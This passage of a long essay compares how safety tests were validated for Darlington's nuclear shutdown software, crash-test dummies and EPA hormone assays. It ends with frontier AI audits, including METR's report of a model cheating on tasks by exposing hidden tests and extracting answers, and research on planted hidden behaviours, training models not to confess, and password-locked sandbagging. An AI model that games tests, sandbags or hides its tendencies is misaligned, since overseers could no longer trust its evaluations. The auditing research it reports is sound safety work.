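Parnas proposed a compromise in January 1989, under which Ontario Hydro could keep its code if inspectors compared it mathematically with its requirements. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the procedure.

AECL and Ontario Hydro first wrote down what each system should do, in tables that paired every condition with a required result. They worked from the existing design documents and the knowledge of reactor specialists, without reference to the code. The conditions in a table must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible input. Here is a simplified rule from a 1989 table that appears in Wassyng and Lawford (2003), *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*:

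| Sensor reading | Required status |
|---|---|
| Below 2,745 | Tripped |
| 2,745 to 2,795 | Same as before |
| Above 2,795 | Not tripped |

A second team used the code to make a similar table for each subprogram, called its program function. The analysts replaced every intermediate variable with an expression in the program's inputs, so the table gave the output directly. A third team, independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables. Where they differed, analysts worked out whether the program would depart from its requirements, and Ontario Hydro's safety division decided what to do.

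Finally, Ontario Hydro and AECL presented the results to the AECB in a walkthrough chaired by an independent consultant. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the material for the board, wrote many of his own proofs and questioned Ontario Hydro when his results differed.

Suppose a programmer had written "2,745 or below" for the first condition instead of "below 2,745". The comparison team would see the difference as soon as it compared the two tables. A tester who ran 3,000 trials, each with a reading chosen at random from the 4,096 that a 12-bit sensor can give, would have a 48% chance of never trying 2,745. Testers who deliberately try boundary values would catch this error, but the comparison also catches errors in places where nobody thought to test.

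The tables could show that the code matched its written requirements, but not that the requirements were right or that the computer would execute the code as written. Asmis says that the AECB relied on testing to check the tools that turned the code into machine instructions, because the tools had a good service record. Bill Kelly, a retired Ontario Hydro engineer who had worked on the inspection, objects in the slides *Parnas Tables* that the inspection ignored "real issues" such as the compiler, timing and arithmetic. His objection is a good reason to keep testing the complete system, which Ontario Hydro did.

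### Effort, findings and cost

The formal inspection ran from August 1989 to February 1990. Craigen and colleagues put the effort at 35 person-years, with 25 to 30 people working at its peak. Ontario Hydro hired Alan Wassyng as a consultant for six weeks, and he stayed for nearly ten months. The teams did the analysis by hand and used spreadsheets only to produce the tables. Kelly shows a subprogram whose 34 executable lines required about 21 pages of tables.

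People on the project disagreed about how important the review's findings were. Parnas said the review exposed a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, and that an ambiguity in the documentation had caused it. Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the work on the requirements, recalled no major discrepancies. Kelly lists among the "misconceptions" about the project the claim that a coding error affected safety. After hearing from both sides, Craigen and colleagues concluded that the inspectors had found discrepancies and that programmers had changed the code in a few cases where safety was at issue.

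Slides from the University of Limerick (2005) report 218 discrepancies at a nuclear plant after six years of careful testing. They do not name the plant, but it is probably Darlington. A discrepancy is any mismatch between documents and code, so most of the 218 may have been harmless.

Ontario Hydro also hired Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at the University of California, Irvine. Her method, fault tree analysis, starts from a dangerous outcome and works backwards through the code to see what could cause it. The analysis found no error that could create a hazard, but it led to 42 changes. It was much narrower than Parnas's inspection, and the AECB did not accept it as a substitute.

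The shutdown computers cost about C$16 million, a quarter of which (C$4 million) went to verification. Kelly puts verification at more than C$18 million and total spending at more than C$30 million. His verification figure comes from a rough calculation that seems to assume 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at C$100 an hour, which is far more labour than 35 person-years.

By either estimate, the delay probably cost more than the inspection. Craigen and colleagues say the delay lasted at least two or three months and perhaps a year, at C$20 million a month in interest. The interest would have come to between C$40 million and C$240 million, while the switch to software was supposed to save C$1 million. The software may not have caused all of the delay, because the plant also had trouble with vibration and bearings. Going back to a hardware system would have meant waiting a year for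 specialised parts.

Flaws in Darlington's shutdown software could not endanger the public until the plant had a licence, whereas at Davis-Besse a reactor with cracked nozzles kept running during the wait. The delay at Darlington instead cost Ontario Hydro money, which gave the utility a strong reason to make the new method work. Once the verification was clearly delaying the licence, Glenn Archinoff, who led the comparison of the tables, had his pick of the utility's best staff.

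### The condition on the licence

In November 1989, after the inspection of the first shutdown system, the AECB allowed operation at low power. It permitted full power in February 1990, when the second inspection was complete. In a letter of 23 February, it called the software "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term. Ontario Hydro would have to redesign the software, but only after defining an appropriate standard. It had until 30 April to propose a programme for doing so.

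The AECB's main concern was maintenance. The inspection applied only to the code as it stood, and the regulator might have to repeat all of it after any change. As an interim measure, the first licence therefore ran for a limited number of years and allowed no changes to the shutdown software. The ban on changes also gave Ontario Hydro another reason to complete the redesign, because until then it could not adapt the software to new needs.

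Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote the standard in consultation with the regulator, and a revision appeared in January 1995. Under its first principle, developers must document the software's required behaviour as mathematical functions. The developers then reorganised the shutdown code so that each likely change would affect one module, or at most a few. As they worked, they checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design, instead of comparing the finished code with the requirements in one step.

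Lawford and Wassyng (2012) report in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* that the team used an automated theorem prover to verify about 70% of the design's more than 200 blocks. People repeated those proofs by hand, because an undetected fault in the prover could have hidden an error in the software. The prover was still useful because the team could rerun its proofs overnight after each change and see which ones failed.

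The AECB agreed to the development process in advance. Its staff then audited samples of the finished work, which the developers could not predict, and went through them with the developers. Wassyng and colleagues consider this sufficient if the regulator already has confidence in the people and the process. Sampling is a good check on general quality, but a small sample can easily miss a rare error, as it could have missed the deep cracks in French pipes.

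The redesigned system went through its own certification, and Wassyng and colleagues date the whole experience from 1989 to 2002. Software that the AECB considered unsuitable for the long term must therefore have stayed in service well into the 1990s. The condition produced a standard and a new design. Wassyng and Lawford view the result favourably, but they are not independent, as both had worked for Ontario Hydro as consultants. According to NRC's biographical note *Alan Wassyng*, a slightly modified version of the method is still in use.

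### The complaint about a moving target

Ontario Hydro's engineers thought the AECB kept changing what it wanted. Rick Hohendorf, who led the team that derived tables from the code, called the work a moving target, and completion always seemed to be two weeks away. Two of the utility's staff later wrote that regulators should agree on standards in advance and not change the rules during design. They also thought the AECB had too much influence over the software's design. Parnas replied that it had influenced only the inspection, and that the inspection would have cost less if the utility had followed his advice to restructure the code first.

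The record partly supports the utility. The AECB started with a Canadian quality standard, switched to an international one in 1988, when the code already existed, and then asked for an inspection whose methods were still changing. Asmis acknowledges that a regulator may have to be stricter about evidence when a new technology has no agreed standards. But the changing rules do not explain why the developers departed from their own plan in 1985 or why they failed to meet their original design standards.

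The AECB could have asked for better requirements from the start. Engineers had written requirements as tables for the US Navy's A-7 aircraft about a decade before the inspection. The new steps at Darlington were deriving tables from the code and proving that they matched the requirements tables.

Kelly's other complaint is that Ontario Hydro paid to prove its software correct and then had to rewrite it, with "no increase in safety". If the original code was already safe, the inspection could not have made it much safer. But the inspection gave the AECB a sound reason to believe the code was safe, which months of testing had not done. By 1992 everyone involved agreed that the plant should have its licence.

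### A small and readable program

The inspection was possible because the program was small. The first shutdown system had about 22,000 lines of code, of which only about 2,500 were executable and the rest were comments. Kelly's estimate for his sample subprogram works out to about C$6,000 per executable line. At that rate, inspecting a program with a million executable lines would cost C$6 billion, although better tools would reduce the cost.

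People had written every line of the code, and others could read it and work out exactly what it did. The specialists could also define the correct response to every combination of inputs, because most of the decisions involved comparing a reading with a limit. Evaluators of a frontier AI model can do neither, so they have to rely mainly on tests of its behaviour. Even at Darlington, the AECB did not require this inspection for the software that controls the reactor in normal operation, because Asmis and his colleagues considered it too laborious for that software.

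## Crash-test dummies and hormone-disrupting chemicals

Canada's nuclear regulator could decide how much proof to require for the Darlington software, but in two American cases Congress had already required sound tests by law. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required car safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", and in 1972 a court relied on those words to postpone the first air bag requirement. The car regulator adopted a better crash-test dummy eight months after the ruling. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to screen pesticides for hormonal effects using "appropriate validated test systems". EPA took thirteen years to order its first tests, and by 2021 it had ordered them for only about 4% of registered pesticides.

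### The air bag standard

In the early 1970s, only about 20 to 30% of Americans used a lap belt, and no more than 5% used a lap belt with a shoulder harness. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car safety standards, therefore wanted *passive restraints*, which protect people without any action on their part. Carmakers argued that only an air bag could meet the agency's requirements.

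NHTSA phased in the rule, which would require full passive protection in every new car from 15 August 1975. Until then, carmakers could fit belts instead, at first with a warning signal and later with an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Belts were a good interim measure for those who wore them. A Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents found no deaths below 60 miles per hour among people wearing both a lap belt and a shoulder harness.

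For the main test, a carmaker had to crash a car into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour with dummies in the seats and record the forces on them. The dummies had to meet J963, a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers. Chrysler, Ford and other carmakers challenged the standard in court.

### The ruling on the dummy

In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, rejected most of the carmakers' arguments. The judges held that NHTSA could require technology that did not exist yet, and that it had enough evidence to prefer passive restraints to belts. But they agreed with the carmakers about the dummy. In their view, an objective test gives identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and compliance depends on instrument readings rather than opinion.

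J963 left important features of a dummy's neck, chest and head unspecified. The neck could be stiff or flexible, which changed the forces on the head. Two dummies with quite different chests could both meet the specification, and the head's construction could vary enough to affect the readings. The engineers responsible for J963 had themselves said that it described a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

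This mattered to carmakers because a car could pass the company's test and fail the government's. Suppose the legal limit on a head-injury measure is 1,000, and in the same crash the company's dummy reads 900 and the government's reads 1,100. The company then faces penalties for a car that passed its own test. It could protect itself by designing for a lower reading, so a loose dummy specification has the effect of a stricter legal limit, even though nobody chose one. If readings from different dummies have a standard deviation of 10% of the average, the company must design for an average of about 840 to have a 97.5% chance of passing a government test. With a standard deviation of 3%, it could design for about 940.

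NHTSA had admitted that the dummy specification was incomplete, but called it the best available. It promised to improve the specification later, and not to penalise a carmaker if two test results differed because of the dummies. The court did not accept the second promise as a solution, because NHTSA itself would have to judge whether the dummies had caused the difference. The judges said the government could make companies invent a safety device, but not the instrument for measuring it at the same time. They struck out the dummy specification and ordered NHTSA to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it issued a better specification.

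Judge William Miller, dissenting in part, thought the ruling would postpone a life-saving device indefinitely. He took "objective" to mean "measurable", and would have required it of the injury limits but not of the dummy. On his reading, NHTSA could have kept its deadline while it improved the dummy. The majority had the better argument about penalties, since a company cannot fairly be fined for the stiffness of a dummy's neck. Miller's concern about delay was also justified, although the dummy was not the main cause of the delay.

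The court considered only whether the test was repeatable and expressly declined to decide whether the dummy predicted human injuries poorly. Under the definition used for weld inspections, repeatability alone does not validate a test, because a test can give the same wrong answer every time.

### How much delay the dummy caused

General Motors had already sent NHTSA suggestions for a tighter specification. NHTSA had pointed out that it could specify the design in detailed drawings, because the dummy was a measuring instrument and not a product for sale. On 1 August 1973, just under eight months after the ruling, the agency adopted detailed specifications for Hybrid II, a dummy that General Motors had developed.

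In March 1971, NHTSA gave carmakers 29 months to prepare for passive restraints. The same lead time, starting in August 1973, would have put the deadline in January 1976, less than five months after the original one. If NHTSA had then waited for the annual model change in the autumn, the dummy would have delayed the requirement by about a year. Instead, the government repeatedly changed its position for almost two decades.

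| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Congress bans compulsory interlocks and gives itself a veto over passive restraint rules |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman declines to require passive restraints and plans a demonstration fleet instead |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, requires them from the 1982 model year, starting with large cars |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration cancels the requirement |
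| 1983 | The Supreme Court finds the cancellation arbitrary |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole requires automatic belts or air bags, phased in by the 1990 model year, unless enough states pass belt laws |
| 1991 | Congress requires air bags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later |

None of these decisions depended on a better dummy. The ruling may have contributed to them indirectly, because it removed air bags as a near-term option and left the interlock as the obvious choice for 1974 models. Drivers hated the interlock, and their anger led to the 1974 law. But NHTSA had allowed interlocks before the ruling, and carmakers would probably have chosen them anyway. Ford soon returned to the Sixth Circuit to contest the amendment that had introduced interlocks.

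In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year once every car had them. Delaying a rule for new cars by one year also delays that point by one year, so the eventual loss is a full year's benefit. By that estimate, the one-year delay over the dummy led to about 12,000 deaths. The estimate now looks high. NHTSA credits frontal air bags with saving about 50,000 people between 1987 and 2017, but fewer than 3,000 in 2017, partly because most people had started wearing belts. Even 3,000 deaths would be a great loss for the sake of a neck specification, but the political delay lasted many times longer than the delay over the dummy.

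### People the dummy did not represent

Hybrid II had the size and weight of an average man. To stop an unbelted man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash, an air bag has to inflate so quickly and forcefully that it can kill a small person who is close to it. Engineers knew about this danger from the start. According to the 1972 ruling, Eaton, an air bag developer, expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard.

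NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to frontal air bags. Most of the dead were children, including infants in rear-facing seats, and many of the others were short drivers who sat close to the steering wheel. More than 80% of those killed were unbelted or improperly restrained. In 1997 NHTSA made it easier for carmakers to fit less forceful bags, and in 2000 it added tests with dummies representing a baby, two older children and a small woman. Nearly 90% of the deaths involved vehicles made before the 1998 model year.

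Air bags saved far more people than they killed, so the deaths they caused do not show that it would have been better to wait until the 1990s. But by 1980 NHTSA had adopted a dummy of a three-year-old to test child seats, and it could have required air bag tests with that dummy long before 2000. Repeating the test with a dummy of an average man taught engineers little about the risk to a child, just as repeating a weld trial with one kind of crack teaches them little about other kinds.

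### The 1996 law on hormonal effects

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that mimic, block or otherwise interfere with hormones. Small hormonal disturbances during pregnancy or early life can have lasting effects. The 1996 law required EPA to develop a screening programme to find out whether pesticides have effects in people similar to those of natural oestrogen, and allowed it to cover other hormonal effects. EPA had to implement the programme by August 1999, report to Congress by August 2000 and provide for the testing of "all pesticide chemicals".

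Congress allowed EPA to use "other scientifically relevant information" as well as validated tests. The agency could therefore act on existing animal studies while it developed new tests, and to some extent it did. Between August 1999 and September 2009, EPA reviewed 1,095 pesticides under its general pesticide law and regulated 79 of them because of their endocrine effects.

EPA also expanded the task. In 1998, on the advice of a committee that included industry, environmental groups and academics, it decided to test for effects on oestrogen, androgens (male hormones) and thyroid hormones, to consider wildlife as well as people, and to include chemicals other than pesticides, which produced a list of about 10,000 chemicals. Each addition had a good scientific reason, but EPA then had to validate many more tests before it could start.

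The committee recommended two tiers of tests. Tier 1 shows whether a chemical can interact with a hormone system, and Tier 2 shows whether the chemical causes harm and at what dose.

### How scientists validate a hormone assay

An assay is a laboratory test for a biological effect. In the uterotrophic assay, one of the 11 in Tier 1, technicians give a chemical to young female rats, or to rats without ovaries, for at least three days and then weigh the uterus. Oestrogen makes the uterus grow, so an unusually heavy uterus suggests that the chemical acts like oestrogen.

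Validation begins with a written protocol and a biological reason to expect the assay to work. One or a few laboratories then look for conditions that could distort the result. Soya in the animals' feed, for example, contains plant oestrogens that can enlarge the uterus by themselves. Next, several laboratories follow the same protocol with coded samples of chemicals known to act like oestrogen strongly, weakly or not at all. The organisers check whether the laboratories agree with each other and with the known answers, and independent scientists review the results.

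Researchers cannot check a chemical test's results directly in people, the way inspectors can cut open a welded plate to look for flaws. They rely mostly on other animal studies and on a small set of well-studied chemicals. With so few chemicals to test against, even a perfect score on ten active ones supports only the claim that the detection rate is at least 74%, as it did for weld inspectors.

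Combining assays also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 11 independent assays gives a false alarm for 5% of inactive chemicals, an inactive chemical has a 43% chance of causing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹¹). EPA therefore had to write guidance on weighing the results together, and it published a draft in 2010 and the final version in 2011.

EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024) shows how slowly this work began. EPA did not set up its validation subcommittee until October 2001, more than two years after the deadline for running the programme. A new committee replaced it in 2004. A scientific panel reviewed the proposed set of Tier 1 assays in March 2008, and EPA began issuing test orders on 29 October 2009, ten years after that deadline.

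### Progress after the first orders

The first list contained 67 chemicals. *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (Cowles and Dix, 2015) reports that EPA sent the chemicals' manufacturers 762 orders, most of them for inert ingredients, which help a pesticide work but do not kill the pest. Many of these companies stopped selling to pesticide makers rather than pay for tests. Eight active ingredients and seven inert ones dropped out, leaving 52 chemicals with test results.

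In June 2015, EPA published its conclusions on all 52 chemicals and recommended 18 for Tier 2 testing. The programme then nearly stopped, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021). The table shows the programme's status in early 2021.

| Group of chemicals | Number | Tests ordered |
|---|---|---|
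| Registered pesticides | 1,315 | Tier 1 for about 4% |
| First list, after withdrawals | 52 | Tier 1 for all |
| First list, recommended for Tier 2 | 18 | Human health tests for 2, wildlife tests for none |
| Second list | 109 | None |

Congress had told EPA to publish the second list by October 2010 and to order tests on 25 of its chemicals each year from fiscal year 2011. At that rate, EPA would have ordered tests on every chemical on the list in about four and a half years. EPA published the list in June 2013 and eight years later had not ordered tests on any of its chemicals.

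EPA took five years and eight months to get from the first orders to published conclusions for the first list, a rate of about nine chemicals a year. The number of registered pesticides grew by about 20 a year between 1999 and 2020, so the backlog would have grown even if EPA had kept its best pace.

The Inspector General also questioned how EPA had handled the 2015 recommendations. Managers used a method that had not gone through public comment or scientific review to re-evaluate 17 chemicals that scientists had recommended for wildlife tests. Their draft concluded that none needed the tests. Because managers did not apply the new method to the 35 chemicals that had been cleared, the re-evaluation could remove false alarms but could not find missed hazards.

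### EPA's reasons and the critics' case

In its reply to the Inspector General, EPA rejected the finding that it had made no meaningful progress. Tier 1 tests were expensive and slow and used many animals, so the agency had spent the previous decade developing faster methods, including automated tests on cells and proteins combined with computer models. EPA had collected data from these methods on oestrogen and androgen activity for about 500 pesticide chemicals, and had used hormone-related effects in risk assessments for more than 100 pesticides.

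EPA (2025) later blamed the problem partly on a lack of quick and affordable methods, and partly on minimal support from leaders during the first Trump administration and repeated White House proposals to eliminate the programme's budget. One employee told the Inspector General that managers had instructed staff to act as if the budget were already gone, but Congress had continued to fund the programme. It received about $7.5 million in fiscal year 2021, enough for at least seven staff, but had only about four.

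The scientific reasons for deferring testing are fairly strong for the years before 2009, when EPA had no validated set of assays. They are much weaker for the years after, because EPA had the tests that the law required and stopped ordering them while it worked on better ones. The faster methods also did not fully replace those tests. The environmental group EWG (2024) points out that the models EPA used to rank pesticides cover only four of the 11 Tier 1 assays.

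The Inspector General cites a 2016 estimate that endocrine-disrupting pesticides cost the United States $42 billion a year. The estimate depends on disputed links between exposure and disease, and nobody knows how much of this cost EPA could have prevented by testing sooner. But if testing had prevented even a thousandth of it, the country would have saved $42 million a year, more than five times the programme's budget, although manufacturers would have had to pay for most of the tests.

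### The 2023 strategy and the settlement

In December 2022, farmworker and environmental groups sued EPA. Alianza Nacional de Campesinas' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) alleged that EPA had missed the August 1999 deadline and failed to test all pesticides. But EPA counted the August 1999 duty as one of the three it had completed out of seven, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024), which former EPA staff wrote. EPA could claim this because it had set up a programme by that August, although it had not yet ordered any tests.

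The plaintiffs' count of chemicals also differs from EPA's. Center for Food Safety's *Groups Sue EPA Over Decades of Inaction on Harmful Endocrine Disrupting Pesticides* says EPA had completed the tests for only 34 pesticides, which equals the 52 chemicals on the first list minus the 18 recommended for further testing.

In October 2023, EPA announced that it would "rebuild" the programme, starting with human effects of conventional pesticides. It had reviewed 403 active ingredients and found adequate oestrogen and androgen data for 86, according to EPA's announcement. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Update* (2023) divides the other 317 into three groups:

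- Group 1 has 30 chemicals that showed activity in the oestrogen or androgen models.
- Group 2 has 126 chemicals that nobody had tested in those models.
- Group 3 has 161 chemicals that showed no activity in them.

Starting with Group 1 was sensible, but Group 3's low priority is harder to justify. As with the French pipes, a low rank is not evidence of safety. If the models detected 90% of chemicals that act on oestrogen or androgen, but a third of all endocrine disruptors acted only on the thyroid, the models would detect just 60% of endocrine disruptors. EWG also noted that published studies had already reported endocrine effects for several Group 3 chemicals.

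In the 2023 update, EPA also closed its review of human effects for all 52 chemicals on the first list. It still recommended wildlife tests for 17 of them, as its scientists had in 2015, but left those tests for later.

The lawsuit ended in a settlement on 12 December 2024. Center for Food Safety's *EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024) called the agreement a landmark. Between 30 September and 25 November of that year, EPA had sent formal demands for data on 24 Group 1 chemicals. A company can run new tests, cite existing data or ask for a waiver, so the demands may not all lead to new tests.

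The programme was still operating in August 2026, when EPA updated its web page *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)*, which links to status reports on all three groups. The programme's methods may have to change again. National Law Review's *EPA Updates New Approach Methods to Replace Animal Testing for Chemical Assessments* (2026) reports that EPA has recommitted to ending all tests on mammals by 2035. Several Tier 1 assays use rats, so EPA will need validated replacements or will have to do without the information those assays provide.

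### Why only one test was finished quickly

The dummy was the easier technical problem. The court had identified three faults, General Motors had already proposed improvements, and NHTSA only had to make one dummy behave like another. EPA had to validate 11 assays of living systems in which the right answer was often uncertain. This explains much of the difference up to 2009, but not why, twelve years later, EPA still had not ordered any tests from its second list.

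NHTSA also had a stronger reason to finish, because it wanted air bags in cars and could not enforce its main safety standard without a dummy specification that would survive a legal challenge. Carmakers gained from delay but did not control the specification. Once NHTSA had set it, opponents of air bags had to persuade Congress, a transportation secretary or a president instead.

EPA controlled both the validation and the timetable, and it lost little by waiting. Manufacturers could keep selling untested pesticides, while farmworkers, consumers and wildlife bore the risk. People who develop a hormonal disorder can rarely trace it to one chemical. EPA faced no automatic consequences when it missed the deadlines of 1999 and 2010. After an earlier Inspector General report in 2011, it agreed to plan and review the programme properly but soon stopped doing so. The plaintiffs achieved more. EPA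 announced its new strategy within a year of their lawsuit and demanded data within two years.

In 2021 the Inspector General asked EPA to consider requiring Tier 1 data, or results from approved newer methods, in every application to register a pesticide. EPA promised a decision by September 2024. Under such a rule, a company could not sell a new pesticide until it had supplied the data. Any delay would therefore lose it money, as happened to Ontario Hydro while it waited for a licence for its reactors.

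## What frontier AI tests can and cannot show

EPA could check its hormone assays against a few chemicals whose effects scientists already knew, but people who test frontier AI have even fewer known cases to work with. The programmers at Darlington wrote their software's behaviour line by line, whereas AI developers train a model on vast amounts of data and then have to find out what it can do. An outside assessor has to combine several kinds of evidence, and some methods have a much better record than others.

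### What an assessor can examine

Even without a validated test of the model, an auditor can compare a developer's safety framework, the published document on how it limits severe risks, with its release decisions, its test logs and what its staff say in interviews. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses automated monitors to flag faulty training tasks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. An auditor could have found this by rechecking a sample of the dismissed warnings.

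Assessors are also familiar with testing security controls. Companies in many industries hire experts to try to break into their systems or seek certification to international standards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider these methods mature, but say that assessors have much less practice judging risks specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

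Evaluators measure a model's capabilities by setting it tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and counting its successes. They test safeguards by trying to get the model to do things its developer has blocked. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both found problems that developers then fixed before release. Anthropic credits the two bodies with materially improving the security of its systems. Getting past a safeguard proves that it has a weakness, but a failed attempt proves much less, because someone more skilled or more patient might succeed.

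The hardest thing to assess is a model's own tendencies, such as whether it cheats, deceives people or takes reckless steps nobody asked for. The methods compare roughly as follows when judged by the standard for weld inspections.

| What the assessor examines | Usual method | How well validated |
|---|---|---|
| Records and practices | Documents, sampled decisions, interviews | Long used in other industries, little tried on AI developers |
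| Security controls | Attempted break-ins, certification | Well established for ordinary computer systems, weak for risks specific to AI |
| Capabilities | Scored tasks | Honest successes are good evidence, failures are weak evidence |
| Safeguards | Attempts to get past them | Finds real holes, but at an unknown detection rate |
| Tendencies | Simulated situations, searches for hidden behaviour | A few trials with planted flaws, with poor to moderate results |

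### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and more than 40 co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. At higher levels, auditors get more time and access and rely less on the company's word. The cost figures are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depended on heavy investment soon after January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Can find | Can miss | Cost | Ready |
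|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
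| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and company processes | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

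Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the demand for audits. The levels rank audits by access and effort, and the claims about what each level "can find" are expert judgements rather than measured detection rates. PISC showed how wrong experts could be about a detailed procedure that nobody had tried on known flaws.

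The proposal is most persuasive when it explains why testing one model is not enough. An auditor may assess a model correctly and still misjudge its developer, who may also run a less restricted version internally or connect the audited model to a new tool the following week. If the developer's network is badly protected, a thief could copy the weights and run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, and to withdraw a finding once the conditions it was based on have changed.

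When the proposal appeared, most outside assessors had no more access than an ordinary user. Those with early access rarely got more than a few weeks and often got only days. Developers sometimes updated a model in the middle of an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at AAL-1.

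### Three answers from one evaluation

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a model software tasks and compares its results with the time skilled people need for them. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people need, at which it succeeds half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the answer. The evaluation's estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

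| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

At 40 hours a week, the estimates range from a day and a half of work to almost seven weeks, and the upper end of the middle estimate's interval is more than five years. None of the three ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for the wrong skill, and leaving it out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

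METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR's independent conclusion depended partly on the developer's own evidence.

METR also saw the model reason about its evaluation environment. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better during the test, so a method that worked on one model may fail on the next. Weld inspectors don't have this problem, because a crack reflects sound the same way whether or not the inspector is being tested.

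METR found the misconduct it had seen somewhat reassuring. The cheating was fairly open, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents, so METR expected that anything worse would have been detected too. If a later model showed far less misconduct, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. For example, if a model misbehaves equally often in two years, but monitors catch 90% of incidents in the first year and 45% in the second, the number of reported incidents halves. METR adds that testing a model before release cannot settle whether it has improved or learned to avoid detection, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

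### Trials with planted flaws

Researchers can create a test case by training a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask auditors to find the flaw. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an early blinded test of this kind, and later teams have extended the idea.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. They planted each behaviour using either sample conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using a weaker or a stronger method.

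The auditor was also an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned its target, submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if another AI model judged at least one of them correct. It audited every target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This gets around some of the target's training not to confess, but the tester has to control the exact text the target receives, which users of a chat service can't do. Tools that read or altered the target's internal workings did worse than the best outside methods. One of them, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

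The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained with documents, but it lost most of its advantage on models trained with sample conversations and the stronger method for teaching them not to confess. Harmful tendencies in a commercial model would probably arise in some other way, and nobody knows which group of test models they would resemble.

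Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence without improving the audit, because the auditor used it too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. The weld inspectors who received better probes and training in the 1980s had similar problems. A stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better. The success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none, because every target had a planted behaviour. An auditor could also get nine guesses out of ten wrong and still be counted as successful.

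*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models as well as models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test. In the main game, run by AISI with two partners, a "red team" trained two models to do worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password. It also prepared three sound models as decoys, with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A "blue team" of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

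The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound models. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5 correct answers. The team relied on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the decoys' odd habits looked suspicious. Probes of the models' internal signals did better on one sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms on the decoys.

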